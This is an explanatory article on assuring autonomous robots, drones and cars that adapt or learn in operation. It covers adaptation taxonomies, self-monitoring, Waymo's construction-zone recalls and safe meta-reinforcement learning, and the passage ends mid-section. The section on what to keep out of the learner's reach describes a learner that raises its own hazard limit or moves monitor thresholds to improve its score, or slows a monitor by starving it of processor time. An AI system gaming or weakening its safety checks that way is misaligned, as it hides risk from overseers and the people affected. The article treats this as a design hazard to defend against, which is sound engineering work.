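# Learning to adapt while staying safe: meta-learning and self-monitoring in autonomous systems

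## What it means for an autonomous system to learn in operation, and what safety assurance demands

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a delivery robot, a drone or a driverless car, that does its job without a person controlling each action. Engineers build many of these systems with machine learning, adjusting a model's numerical parameters (weights) until it performs well on example data rather than writing out every rule. Most of these models don't change after deployment, but some systems keep adapting their behaviour in operation to cope with a worn part, a heavier load or an unfamiliar street. Safety assurance is the work of justifying, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and most of it has traditionally taken place before deployment. If the system changes afterwards, that evidence may no longer apply.

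*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) describes a hypothetical parcel robot that must detect the edges of city pavements to work out where it is. Suppose its developer has tested it in fair weather on a selection of downtown streets, and a regulator has approved it for those streets. The city then paints some pavement edges bright red to mark no-stopping zones for cars. The robot's edge detector may now miss the boundary, which on a busy street can send the robot into traffic. The robot is unchanged and may well cope, but every test behind the approval used unpainted edges, so the approval gives no reason to expect that it will.

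Safety engineers would call it a hazard when the robot rolls off the pavement. Diemert and Weber adopt Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident in worst-case surroundings. An approaching van turns the robot's error into an accident, but the same error does no harm on an empty street. Safety therefore depends on both the robot and its street, so testing the edge detector alone cannot establish it.

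The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the designers mean the system to work and have argued that it is safe. It can be an area on a map. Waymo, the US robotaxi company, has a map of its domain for Northern California, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expanded area on 21 November 2025. A narrow domain removes much of the uncertainty but makes the system less useful. Conditions inside the domain can still change, as when the red paint appears on streets that the robot was already permitted to use.

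A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below and test results or analyses at the bottom. The claim "the robot stays on the pavement" would rest on "the detector finds the edge reliably", which would rest on the downtown tests and an assumption that pavements in service look like those in the tests. The paint makes that assumption false, so the claims above it lose their support, even though nobody has shown them to be wrong. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of US research workshops, makes the general point that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so engineers cannot settle it once and for all.

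### Four cases that need different evidence

What the developer owes next depends on how the robot responds to the paint.

A fixed model keeps the weights it had at approval. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current AI models in general learn essentially nothing once deployed, and that if a model fits its surroundings badly, human experts have to build a new one from new data. The operator of a fixed robot can keep it off the painted streets, or run new tests to see whether the old detector copes. The existing evidence is at least still about the software the robot is running. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration calls such models "learned AI" and expects the developer to consider from the start the range of conditions the product will meet over its whole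 life.

Other robots switch between prepared settings. The robot might carry several detector profiles for different pavements and weather, and its software would select one at run time. Mario Trapp, in Fraunhofer's *Understanding Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022), writes that engineers usually restrict safety-relevant systems to this kind of adaptation. One of his examples is a path planner with several alternative algorithms, each with its own parameters for maximum speed and minimum distance. Because engineers define the permitted modes and their constraints beforehand, they can analyse the whole set before deployment. The analysis is still a lot of work, since even a few modes with a few parameters each give a huge number of combinations. Switching also may not help if nobody prepared a profile for red edges.

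With offline retraining, the operator collects images of painted edges, trains a new version away from the street, tests it and sends it to the robots. The FAA regards this as a series of fixed models. Each version goes through safety assurance again, and the time this takes limits how often the developer can issue updates.

Waymo's experience on freeways in 2026 is a good argument for that rule. In April its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in six events, and on 18 May seven cars passed between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 3,871 vehicles. In it, Waymo attributes the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted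 freeway driving, began to resume it on 25 June, and had new software on every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The company did not specify whether it had retrained a model, but any replacement version raises the same question. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury.

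On 11 November the California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV acted because Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones despite corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The incident counts don't include the distance driven, so they can't settle whether the June software lowered the rate, but they do show that the problem continued. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating whether an earlier Waymo fix, a 2025 software recall, had worked.

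A model that learns in operation updates its weights while the robot is on the pavement, using the images it captures there. The FAA calls this "learning AI" and says in its roadmap that "it is not possible to qualify each version". Assurance therefore has to address the learning itself, either through safeguards in the operating environment or as part of the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic and warns that such a system may pick up anomalous or inaccurate information, or lessons that do not generalise, and become less safe than it was at the start. For example, after a week on pavements with red edges, the robot's detector might treat any red stripe as the end of the pavement. If each robot learns separately, a fleet of a hundred could also soon be running a hundred different models.

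The line between offline retraining and learning in use can look blurry, since both may draw on data from the street. What matters for safety is whether the developer had control of a version, and could test it, before it began to steer anything. The FAA avoided the common terms "off-line" and "on-line" learning because readers might take them to refer to an internet connection. (Diemert and Weber cut the field differently, into four types of adaptation according to what each does to safety-critical functions and to the safety case.)

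### The managed system and the system that manages it

Designers of self-adaptive systems usually separate the part that does the job from the part that changes it. The managed system acts in the world, which for the robot means finding the pavement edge and steering. The managing system monitors the managed system and its surroundings, and changes the managed system's configuration. Trapp argues for this separation because, when programmers scatter adaptation through the code as nested if-then-else statements, nobody can tell how many configurations the system has without analysing the code. Without a description of those configurations, engineers can hardly assure them.

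The managing system commonly runs a cycle called MAPE-K, in which it monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using shared knowledge. Trapp credits the cycle to a 2003 paper by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess. On the painted street, the cycle would run roughly as follows.

1. Monitor: the software records camera images, the detector's outputs and the robot's position, and updates a model of the current state in the shared knowledge store.
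2. Analyse: it compares that state with the adaptation goals that the designers set. If the robot is falling short of them, it generates candidate configurations.
3. Plan: it selects a candidate and works out how to get there, perhaps by stopping the robot before loading a different detector.
4. Execute: it makes the change. The next round of monitoring then provides data on whether the change helped.

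In a system that learns in use, the candidate can be a new set of weights, and the execute step installs it.

Nothing in this cycle ensures that a change is safe. Diemert and Weber give two deliveries per operating hour as an example of an adaptation goal. A managing system that pursued only that goal would favour a fast configuration over a careful one. The research agenda in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes an extended cycle, MAPLE-K, which adds a "legitimate" step to check the safety of a plan before the robot carries it out. The agenda still lists verifying adaptive behaviour under uncertainty as an open challenge.

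The split also helps designers find hazards. Only the managed system interacts directly with the environment, so the managing system can cause harm only indirectly, by choosing a bad configuration or making the change at a bad moment. Diemert and Weber infer that designers can focus their search on the boundary between the managed system and its environment, but add that designers must also analyse every adaptation the managing system can make. The managing system will be unable to handle some situations. For those, Trapp wants an outer loop in which engineers receive a report of the failure and revise the goals or the managing system itself.

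### Meta-learning and meta-understanding

On its first painted street the robot might collect a few dozen useful images, far fewer than ordinary training needs. Meta-learning is training over many related tasks so that a system can learn a new one from little data. The developer might train the detector on hundreds of pavement types and score how well it does on each type after seeing only a handful of images. Training then favours weights from which the detector adapts quickly. The range of situations in that training, with their probabilities, is called the task distribution, and it limits how useful this ability to adapt is. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, a 2020 study of recurrent neural networks (networks that carry a memory from one input to the next), supports the view that such training yields learners that combine new data with the probabilities of their training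 tasks in the statistically best way. This result is relative to those probabilities, so it gives no assurance about a detector on a painted street if its training tasks included nothing like a painted edge. Recurrent networks can also adapt with their weights frozen, because the change happens in the memory, so an assessor who checks only that the weight file is the same could mistake a learning system for a fixed one.

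Fast learning is of little use if the managing system cannot determine when to start it, or when to stop the robot instead. To decide, the managing system needs data on the street and on how well the managed system can operate there. Meta-understanding is a system's usable model of its own knowledge, abilities and limits. Self-monitoring is the set of measurements and tests that build this model and update it during operation. In the robot, the model might be an estimate of the detector's error on each type of pavement, with a flag for types with no data.

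The idea comes from metacognition, the psychological term for thinking about one's own thinking. A student uses metacognition when they judge that they have not understood a chapter and reread it. In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described metacognition as having two levels. The object level does the work, while the meta level receives information about that work (monitoring) and sends changes back to the object level (control). *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) applies this account to machines. The two levels clearly resemble the managed and managing system, except that in metacognition the object level is itself a process of thinking or learning.

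Rao and Advani's meta level is a language model that supervises the training of another model. It reads measurements from the training run and may adjust settings such as the learning rate within fixed bounds, but it cannot change the weights. In a robotic reaching task with deliberately poor training settings, it raised the rate of safe success from 0.413 to 0.705 under overly cautious settings and from 0.121 to 0.764 under overly aggressive ones. These results are encouraging for feasibility, but they rest on three runs per condition and on failures the researchers introduced deliberately. A separate program checked only that each change stayed within bounds, not whether it was wise. Rao and Advani state that the bounds do not formally guarantee safety, and they do not claim that the model has introspective awareness.

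Other engineers use the same vocabulary for different mechanisms. In *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy* (2021), the "metacognitive" layer monitors safety constraints and changes the reward that a lower-level learner pursues. Dupoux and colleagues propose a "System M" that mainly directs learning, by switching between observation and action. Topcu and colleagues use "self-awareness" to mean simply an understanding of limits. Meta-understanding has no fixed meaning in engineering, so a developer's claim that a system has it tells an assessor very little. The assessor still has to ask which quantities the system measures, how well they track real errors and what happens when they cross a threshold. The FAA avoids human-centred language about AI altogether, because such language blurs the designer's responsibility for what the system does.

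### Why verification does not carry over

Suppose the meta level works well and the robot starts to learn at the right moment. The safety case is still in trouble. Write $c$ for the robot's controller (all the software that decides how it moves), $E$ for the set of conditions in its operational domain, and $\varphi$ for a safety property such as "the robot stays on the pavement". A verification result then has the form

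$$\text{for every } e \in E:\quad (c, e) \models \varphi,$$

which reads: in every condition $e$ in the domain, controller $c$ satisfies $\varphi$. A mathematical proof can establish this outright, while tests can only support it statistically. Either way the result concerns one particular controller in assumed conditions.

Red paint creates a condition $e'$ outside $E$, which the result does not cover. When the robot learns, a new controller $c'$ replaces $c$. There is no result for $c'$ on the painted street or on the old grey streets, where the evidence applied only to $c$. Training on red edges may have made the detector worse at grey ones. So the robot may be driving better than before while its safety case covers less. And because the robot learns in response to changed conditions, it relies on a new controller just when those conditions are least familiar.

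Topcu and colleagues consider this perhaps the most remarkable difference between autonomous systems and conventional safety-critical ones. They propose that engineers verify provisionally, then keep re-validating the assumptions and revising the design. To complete verification before deployment, engineers would need a much stronger result, covering every controller the learning procedure could produce in every condition that could trigger learning. To state that result, they would have to describe in advance the conditions that the original safety case failed to foresee.

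## Deciding what the system may change

If developers first restrict what learning may produce, they don't need to verify every possible controller. This restriction is the first design decision because it determines how much evidence developers must collect before deployment and how much the system must gather during operation. Diemert and Weber's 2022 paper sorts adaptations on this basis into four types, numbered 0 to III. Each adaptation is classified separately, so one robot may have adaptations of several types.

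The example system is a water heater. A controller sets the heating power from the measured water temperature, using numbers called gains that determine how strongly it reacts to an error. The engineers have prepared ten sets of gains, and the managing system switches between them as conditions change. The hazard is water flowing out at more than 90 °C for more than 2 seconds.

### The four types

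A Type 0 adaptation has no effect on any safety-critical function. Suppose the managing system changes only how often the heater reports its energy use. The safety case then needs an argument that reporting is separate from heating. If that argument holds, the evidence about temperature control stays valid. But separation can fail in ways that are easy to miss. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, give the example of a measuring probe that makes so many network requests that the controller's critical tasks run short of processor time.

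Type I adaptations do affect a safety function, but the managing system may choose only from a fixed set of options, and the engineers have shown each option to be safe in every condition the system might meet. Write $C$ for the ten heater settings and $\varphi$ for the property that outflow never stays above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. With $E$ again standing for the conditions in the operational domain, the safety case must establish

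$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ and every } e \in E:\quad (c, e) \models \varphi.$$

If a water heater can choose only among ten settings, each shown to be safe, a bad choice may give people lukewarm water but not an unsafe setting. The developer still has to argue that the heater cannot end up with an eleventh setting. Diemert and Weber tell analysts to look for software defects that select an option outside the set, faults in the component that applies the change, and corruption of the stored set. Checking each setting on its own is also not enough, because rapid switching between two controllers can destabilise a system that either one alone would keep stable. So the developer should also prove, for instance, that switching is safe if each setting stays in place for a minimum time.

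In Type II the set is still fixed, but an option may be safe only under added conditions. An aggressive heater setting might work well at high flow and then overheat the water when somebody half-closes a tap, because the same power now goes into less water. Its proof would cover only the conditions $E_c$ in which the flow stays above some minimum. The requirement then has two parts:

$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ and every } e \in E_c:\quad (c, e) \models \varphi, \qquad \text{and, in operation, } e_t \in E_c,$$

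where $e_t$ is the present condition and $c$ in the second part is the active setting. Engineers prove the first part before deployment. The managing system has to supply the second. Before it applies an option, it adds evidence that the conditions hold to a dynamic assurance case, which is a safety case with parts that the system fills in during operation.

A check at the moment of switching isn't enough, because the flow can drop a minute later. Suppose the outflow would reach 90 °C at a time $t_{\text{heat}}$ after the drop. The heater then has to detect the drop, switch settings and cool the outflow again in time:

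$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{cool}} \le t_{\text{heat}} + 2\ \text{s}.$$

If $t_{\text{heat}}$ is 3 seconds, the whole sequence has 5 seconds. Diemert and Weber classify their heater as Type II. One of the eight unsafe actions they found in it is of this kind, because a late flow reading leads the managing system to choose gains for conditions that no longer exist.

Type III covers all other changes that affect safety, where engineers either have not defined the options in advance or cannot show before deployment that the options are safe. The managing system must therefore assess each candidate during operation and record the result in the safety case as part of making the change. The heater becomes Type III if a neural network computes new gains from recent measurements, since engineers may never have examined those gains. The developer can't argue beforehand that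 the gains are safe, but can argue that the assessment will reject unsafe ones, that it will finish in time, and that the heater has a safe configuration to use if no candidate passes.

Each of those claims can fail, and sometimes the danger is that the system doesn't change. Diemert and Weber describe an example in DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network that reports incidents to security staff. Interference disrupts the network, and the planning software can't find a configuration that satisfies all of the conflicting adaptation goals. It therefore issues no plan, some sensors stay cut off, and an incident goes unreported.

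### What learning may decide

Using a neural network does not by itself make the heater Type III. The network could have ten outputs, one for each prepared setting, and learn for years which setting saves the most energy. If all ten settings are safe in every condition and ordinary code limits the switching, the adaptation stays in Type I, because none of the safety evidence depends on the network's weights, even if they change every day.

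A system can also be Type III without learning anything. Diemert and Weber classify UNDERSEA, an unmanned underwater vehicle, as Type III because it generates candidate speeds and sensor settings during its mission. It also verifies them during the mission using probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a modelled system is to violate a requirement.

Developers can most easily misjudge the role of learning in Type II. Suppose the parcel robot has one proven detector profile for grey pavement edges and another for red ones, and a learned classifier decides which kind of street the robot is on. Each profile is safe only on its own kind of street, so the classifier's output is also the evidence that the chosen profile is safe to use. The safety case therefore rests on a learned component, even though the classifier seems only to choose among approved profiles. An assessor should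 ask of every learned component which safety claim would fail if its output were wrong.

### Moving a function to a lower type

Lower types need less evidence from the field, so designers have a reason to give each function the lowest type possible. For example, the developer of the heater whose network computes its own gains could run that network in a laboratory, pick ten settings that cover most of what it produces, and prove the range of flow in which each is safe. The heater would then be Type II and would no longer have to assess unfamiliar gains, but it might have no good setting for a household unlike those in the laboratory.

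Suppose three of the ten settings prove safe at any flow. The developer can reach Type I by keeping only those three, and the safety case then no longer depends on the flow sensor. The three will probably be the most cautious, so water will heat more slowly in every home, including those where a faster setting would have been safe. The developer could also fit an independent valve that shuts off the outflow before the hazard occurs. Changing the gains might then count as Type 0, but only if the valve keeps working however often the controller's mistakes trigger it.

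A permitted set can be a continuous region instead of a short list. According to *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), a system that operates far from any safety boundary needs no check on its changes if they stay within a region where every point is safe. The heater's developer could let the learner vary the gains continuously between proven limits, which allows finer tuning than choosing from a list of ten. Proving a region safe is feasible for two or three gains but far harder for a vision network with millions of weights, where the region that engineers can prove safe may be too small to include any useful change.

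The region can also depend on circumstances. In *Modeling Safe Adaptation Spaces for Self-Adaptive Systems Using Contextual Safety Concept Trees* (Kreutz, Weiß and Trapp, 2025), engineers model the possible adaptations before deployment, together with the contexts in which each is safe. During operation, the system infers from its observations which adaptations are currently safe, and the managing system can search freely among them. Because the observations are imprecise, the method uses fuzzy inference, which works with degrees of truth instead of a plain yes or no. Kreutz and colleagues found the method suitable in a mobile-robot case study. The method is close to Type II and has the same weakness, because a system that misreads its context will allow the wrong set of adaptations.

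On the painted street, a Type I or Type II robot without a profile for red edges has to stop and wait for its developer, while a Type III robot might learn the new edge that afternoon. For a parcel robot, stopping usually means only a late parcel, so the lower type looks like a good choice. An aircraft with a damaged wing can't stop and wait, so Type III may be worth the added burden there. Some developers aim for Type III from the start. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) describes the European project RoboSAPIENS, whose robots are meant to handle unknown situations by themselves, using the MAPLE-K cycle with its added safety check.

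### What to keep out of the learner's reach

Some components have to stay fixed while the learner changes, because they determine whether its changes are acceptable. Training adjusts whatever it can adjust to improve a score. If the heater's score counts violations of the temperature limit, and training can also alter the limit, then raising the limit to 95 °C improves the score as surely as cooling the water does. The learner should therefore have no means of changing:

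- The hazard limits, such as 90 °C for 2 seconds, and the safety conditions attached to each option. People set these by judging how much harm is acceptable.
- The set of permitted options, or the boundary of the permitted region. If this changes, a Type I system can start using untested settings while its safety case still describes the old ones.
- The monitors, including their alarm thresholds. If learning can move a threshold, a fall in the number of alarms no longer means that the risk has fallen.
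- The update check and its test data. A model that has trained on the test data can pass without having become any safer.
- The fallback controller and the switch that activates it. The system needs them most when the learner has gone wrong, so a fault in the learner must not be able to spread to them.
- A stored copy of the last configuration known to work, and the means of restoring it.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, recommends keeping the stored copy (SCSC, 2022). It adds that going back to that copy may be undesirable if the update addressed a serious flaw, so every system also needs a safe state that it can hold for a considerable time. The Club says that developers should prevent unauthorised adaptations, but that the idea of authorisation does not apply to learning in operation, because such learning is a normal part of use and the developer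 has assured the mechanism before release. A system that learns in operation depends even more on the protected list, because nobody approves its individual changes.

*Real-DRL* (2025) builds this separation into the controller. The learner may act only in a "self-learning space" that lies inside the larger set of safe states, and a separate trusted controller brings the system back when it leaves that space. The margin between the two is needed because no controller can reverse a dangerous movement instantly. Write protection alone would not guarantee this independence. If the monitor and the learner share a processor, heavy training can delay the monitor without changing its code, much as the network requests did in the Type 0 example.

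Fixed safeguards can be too cautious in some conditions and unsafe in others. Trapp, in Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), discusses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the distance that a driverless car must keep. One parameter is the maximum deceleration, which is much lower on snow than on a dry road. A single worst-case value makes the car too cautious in good weather, and an optimistic one makes it dangerous in snow, so Trapp wants the safeguard to adapt to the road. This is compatible with the protected list if engineers write and prove the rule that sets the parameter and the learner cannot edit it. The safeguard then has its own Type II adaptation, and the estimate of the road's condition becomes safety-critical. Trapp would leave decisions about acceptable risk to human engineers: "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow".

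### What researchers see as the obstacles

Researchers who work on self-adaptive systems also regard assurance as the hard part. In the second stage of a survey reported in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021) asked 51 researchers what makes uncertainty difficult to handle in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. Respondents could tick any of four challenges, and 44 ticked providing assurances that the system meets its goals. More than half ticked each of the other three, which were making adaptation work at scale, integrating machine learning into it, and making it act ahead of a change. The questionnaire supplied these options, so the figures don't show what respondents would have named unprompted.

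The free-text comments, from 25 respondents, are more informative. Seven urged caution, for reasons including the risk of decisions in novel situations and the likelihood that a learning system will behave incorrectly early in its operation. Some wrote that machine learning makes formal guarantees hard to compute. Six comments concerned incomplete knowledge of the environment. Another seven concerned people, who may have to work alongside a system without understanding what it does or why, and three raised ethical decisions with no agreed right answer.

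The same researchers disagreed about whether self-adaptive systems can deal only with changes that their designers anticipated, which bears directly on Type III. Fifteen thought so, arguing that a system cannot monitor a change that nobody foresaw or handle one that nobody built it for. Thirty-six disagreed. Many of them looked to learning, and a few suggested a default fail-safe action. In the parcel robot's case, the two sides may both be partly right. The robot can notice that its detector has become unsure even if nobody foresaw red paint, but a monitor that relies on the detector's confidence will miss the change if the detector is confidently wrong about the red edge.

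Hezavehi and colleagues collected these answers in 2019 and early 2020 from conference and seminar participants and invited experts, some of them PhD students. The answers are several years old and do not represent companies that have to get products approved. Based on the survey, the researchers also called for a standardised account of uncertainty and its sources. Simula's *UncerTax* has since proposed a common vocabulary for self-adaptive robots.

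### How well the four types hold up

The taxonomy is a conceptual proposal, which Diemert and Weber first illustrated with a toy heater. The most direct work building on it is their own 2023 paper, which uses the types to decide which causes of hazards an analyst must consider. They applied the method to three systems and found 8 unsafe actions in the heater, 29 in DeltaIoT and 45 in UNDERSEA. The heater is Type II and the other two are Type III, but the systems also differ greatly in complexity, so these counts can't show that Type III is more dangerous. Diemert and Weber showed that they could apply the types themselves, but they did not test whether independent analysts would reach the same results, or whether their method finds more hazards than the ordinary one.

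The types also describe only adaptations that work as intended. A Type 0 label is therefore not evidence that a faulty adaptation is harmless, so the hazard analysis still has to cover faulty adaptations.

Diemert and Weber have changed the definition of Type II since 2022. The 2022 version required the constraints to tighten with every adaptation, so a heater that had moved to a setting with stricter conditions could never return to the earlier one. They now allow the return if the conditions for the earlier setting hold, and keep the old rule as a special case called Type IIb.

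The boundary between Types I and II depends on how the developer describes the operational domain. "Safe in every condition" can only mean every condition that the engineers considered. If they assumed unpainted edges without writing it down, the adaptation may be Type I on paper, but it is Type II in practice, with a condition that nobody monitors.

Newer designs combine features of Types II and III. The manager in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) keeps a library of plans and verifies them again for each new situation. In one example, a plan had to reach its second goal before its third with a probability of at least 0.8. On a new map, its worst-case probability was 0.793, and no other stored plan passed, so the manager had to generate a new one, which it may deploy only after verification. The library resembles Type II, but the manager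 verifies plans during operation, as in Type III.

SAVE, the method in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026), also verifies controllers during operation. It blocks access to the most critical situation, checks the requirements again, and repeats this until no violation remains or it reaches a set limit and reports failure. This is Type III by the 2023 definitions, but SAVE makes the system safe by narrowing what it may do, which is close to the idea behind Type IIb.

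Trapp notes that the field has no commonly accepted taxonomy and classifies systems by how deep the adaptation goes. The shallowest adaptation changes only components and their settings, a deeper one also changes the safety requirements, and the deepest changes even the judgement of risk. For example, a driverless people mover travelling above 5 km/h stops when pedestrians come too close, but in a crowd that rule would keep it from ever setting off again. From a standstill it therefore follows a different safety concept, edging into gaps while monitoring whether people are paying attention and moving aside. Trapp considers this a deep change because the safety requirements change. In Diemert and Weber's scheme it could be an ordinary Type II adaptation, provided that engineers had prepared both concepts and proved the conditions for each.

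## Training the system to adapt quickly within safety constraints

A Type III system learns in service, so its controller does not fit its conditions until it has learned. A drone that needed ten thousand flights to adapt to a heavier load would probably crash many times along the way. Meta-learning can cut the number of flights to a handful, which removes most of those chances to crash. But the drone can still crash on its first flight, so training has to control how the system behaves while it adapts as well as how fast it adapts.

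Most of the methods use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) to collect more reward. A task is one set of conditions and goals, such as flying a given route with a given payload. An episode is one attempt at a task, such as a single flight. During meta-training, the system practices many tasks, usually in a simulator, where crashes do no physical damage.

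### A starting point that a few steps can adjust

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method now known as MAML. It looks for initial weights from which ordinary training makes fast progress on any task in the distribution. Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does, by taking gradient steps. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If $\theta$ stands for the initial weights and $L_i$ for the loss on task $i$, one step of size $\alpha$ gives the adapted weights

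$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta),$$

and MAML chooses the $\theta$ that makes the losses after this step as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i).$$

For reinforcement learning, the training loop runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. Run the current policy for a few episodes on each task, and use them to take a gradient step. This produces one adapted policy per task.
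3. Run each adapted policy for new episodes on its own task and record the loss.
4. Change the initial weights so that the losses in step 3 fall, then start again.

After deployment, the system needs only step 2 to adapt to a new task. It can repeat that step as long as it keeps improving.

This objective ignores the loss before adaptation, which can be high, as a toy example shows. Suppose a controller has a single adjustable number $\theta$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ on task A and $0.05(\theta-1)^2$ on task B, and the step size is 0.9. Joint training on both tasks, without meta-learning, settles at $\theta \approx 0.09$, close to the best value for A, because an error of the same size produces a larger loss on A. MAML settles at about 0.89. One gradient step closes 90% of the distance to A's best value but only 9% of the distance to B's, so starting near B's best value gives a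 lower combined loss after the step. That loss is 0.0045 from MAML's starting point and 0.034 from joint training's. Before the step, however, the loss on task A is 0.40 at MAML's starting point and only 0.004 at joint training's.

MAML can therefore produce a starting policy that performs badly on a task, provided that one update corrects it. This is worthwhile in a simulator, but a real robot has to run the uncorrected policy in the world to collect the data for that update. In the reinforcement-learning version, each further gradient step also needs new episodes from the latest policy.

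Zhang, Tei and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Self-Adaptive System*, built a MAML-style learner into the MAPE-K loop. Their example is a robot that crosses a building with blocked passages. Engineers model the map, the robot's motors and its goals separately, and software combines three maps, two motor speeds and three goals into 18 training tasks. In a case study on a robotic system, the learner found a new policy in 0.63% of the time needed by a method that evolves its policy online. The new policy was the best possible one in most cases, which is encouraging for performance, but a safety assessor would still ask about the other cases.

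### A network that infers the task

A system can also adapt without changing any weights. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEARL, a method that separates identifying the task from acting well in it. An inference network takes the system's recent transitions (each a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state) and outputs a probability distribution over $z$, a short list of numbers that describes the task. The policy receives $z$ as an extra input, so a different $z$ produces different behaviour from the same weights.

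PEARL has no transitions from a new task at first, so it draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution. It then acts for a whole episode as if that guess were right, feeds the resulting transitions to the inference network, draws a better-informed $z$ and tries again. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less meta-training experience than earlier methods on six simulated control benchmarks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, describes PEARL as a frequently used benchmark for other methods.

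The first episode is the obvious danger, because the system acts on a guess, without any data about the task. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) focuses on this phase.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives the policy the whole distribution over possible tasks instead of one guess. A recurrent network updates the system's belief about the task at every time step, and the policy receives both the best estimate and its uncertainty. During training, a second network must predict past and future states and rewards from that belief, so the belief has to contain useful information. The training objective counts all the reward the system collects while it is still learning, so the policy learns to explore only where the information is worth the reward given up to get it.

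In the VariBAD gridworld, the goal is hidden somewhere in a known area, and each episode lasts 15 steps. An agent that samples guesses, as PEARL does, walks to one possible location, then another, and often crosses the same cells again. It needs six episodes to match an agent that is given the goal's location. The ideal strategy searches the possible cells in order and reaches the goal by the second episode, and VariBAD reaches it by the third.

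If the reward penalizes collisions, VariBAD's objective includes the collisions that happen during learning, while MAML's excludes those before the update. VariBAD is therefore the better starting point for safe adaptation, although a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

### Results on real drones

Meta-learned controllers already work on hardware. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors) with different properties and trained a separate teacher policy for each. They then trained one student policy, with only 2,084 parameters, to imitate all the teachers. The student flew 10 real quadrotors that weighed between 32 g and 2.4 kg and had different motors, propellers and flight-control hardware. It adapted to each within milliseconds, without any training on that drone. Tests included indoor and outdoor flight,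 wind, mismatched propellers, and people poking the drone in flight.

In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a real quadrotor updates its model of how it moves. The method adjusts only about 1% of the model's parameters so that updates are fast enough for the onboard computer. With 35% extra payload, the quadrotor followed its path more closely than a version that did not adapt.

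This is strong evidence that a drone can adapt quickly enough for flight, and a learning phase of a few milliseconds leaves little time for an accident. But the evidence doesn't give an assessor an upper limit on how often a drone will leave its safe region. To get one, developers have to make safety part of the problem that training solves.

### Safety as a constraint

The standard tool is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process describes a task in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and a CMDP adds a safety signal that training may not trade away for reward. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, define it by:

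- a set of states and a set of actions,
- the probabilities of the starting states,
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and action,
- a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$,
- a safety signal $c(s,a)$ between −1 and 1, where negative values are bad,
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less.

A policy $\pi$ then has a reward value and a safety value,

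$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad V_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

and training looks for the policy with the largest $V_r$ among those with $V_c \ge 0$.

The main weakness of this definition is that $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many episodes, so safe episodes can offset dangerous ones. The same can happen between moments within an episode. The discount also gives distant dangers little weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an event fifty steps ahead counts for about 0.5% as much as the same event now.

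Some earlier work estimated risk instead of proving a bound on it. *MESA* (2021) meta-trains a network to predict how risky an action is, using recorded data from environments with different dynamics. It then uses a small dataset to adapt this network to a new environment before letting the system learn there. The method cut constraint violations by about half compared with earlier algorithms.

### One cautious policy and a growing share for a better one

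Ni and Kamgarpour wanted every policy the system runs on an unknown task to satisfy the constraint, including those it runs before it identifies the task. Their training phase takes place in a simulator.

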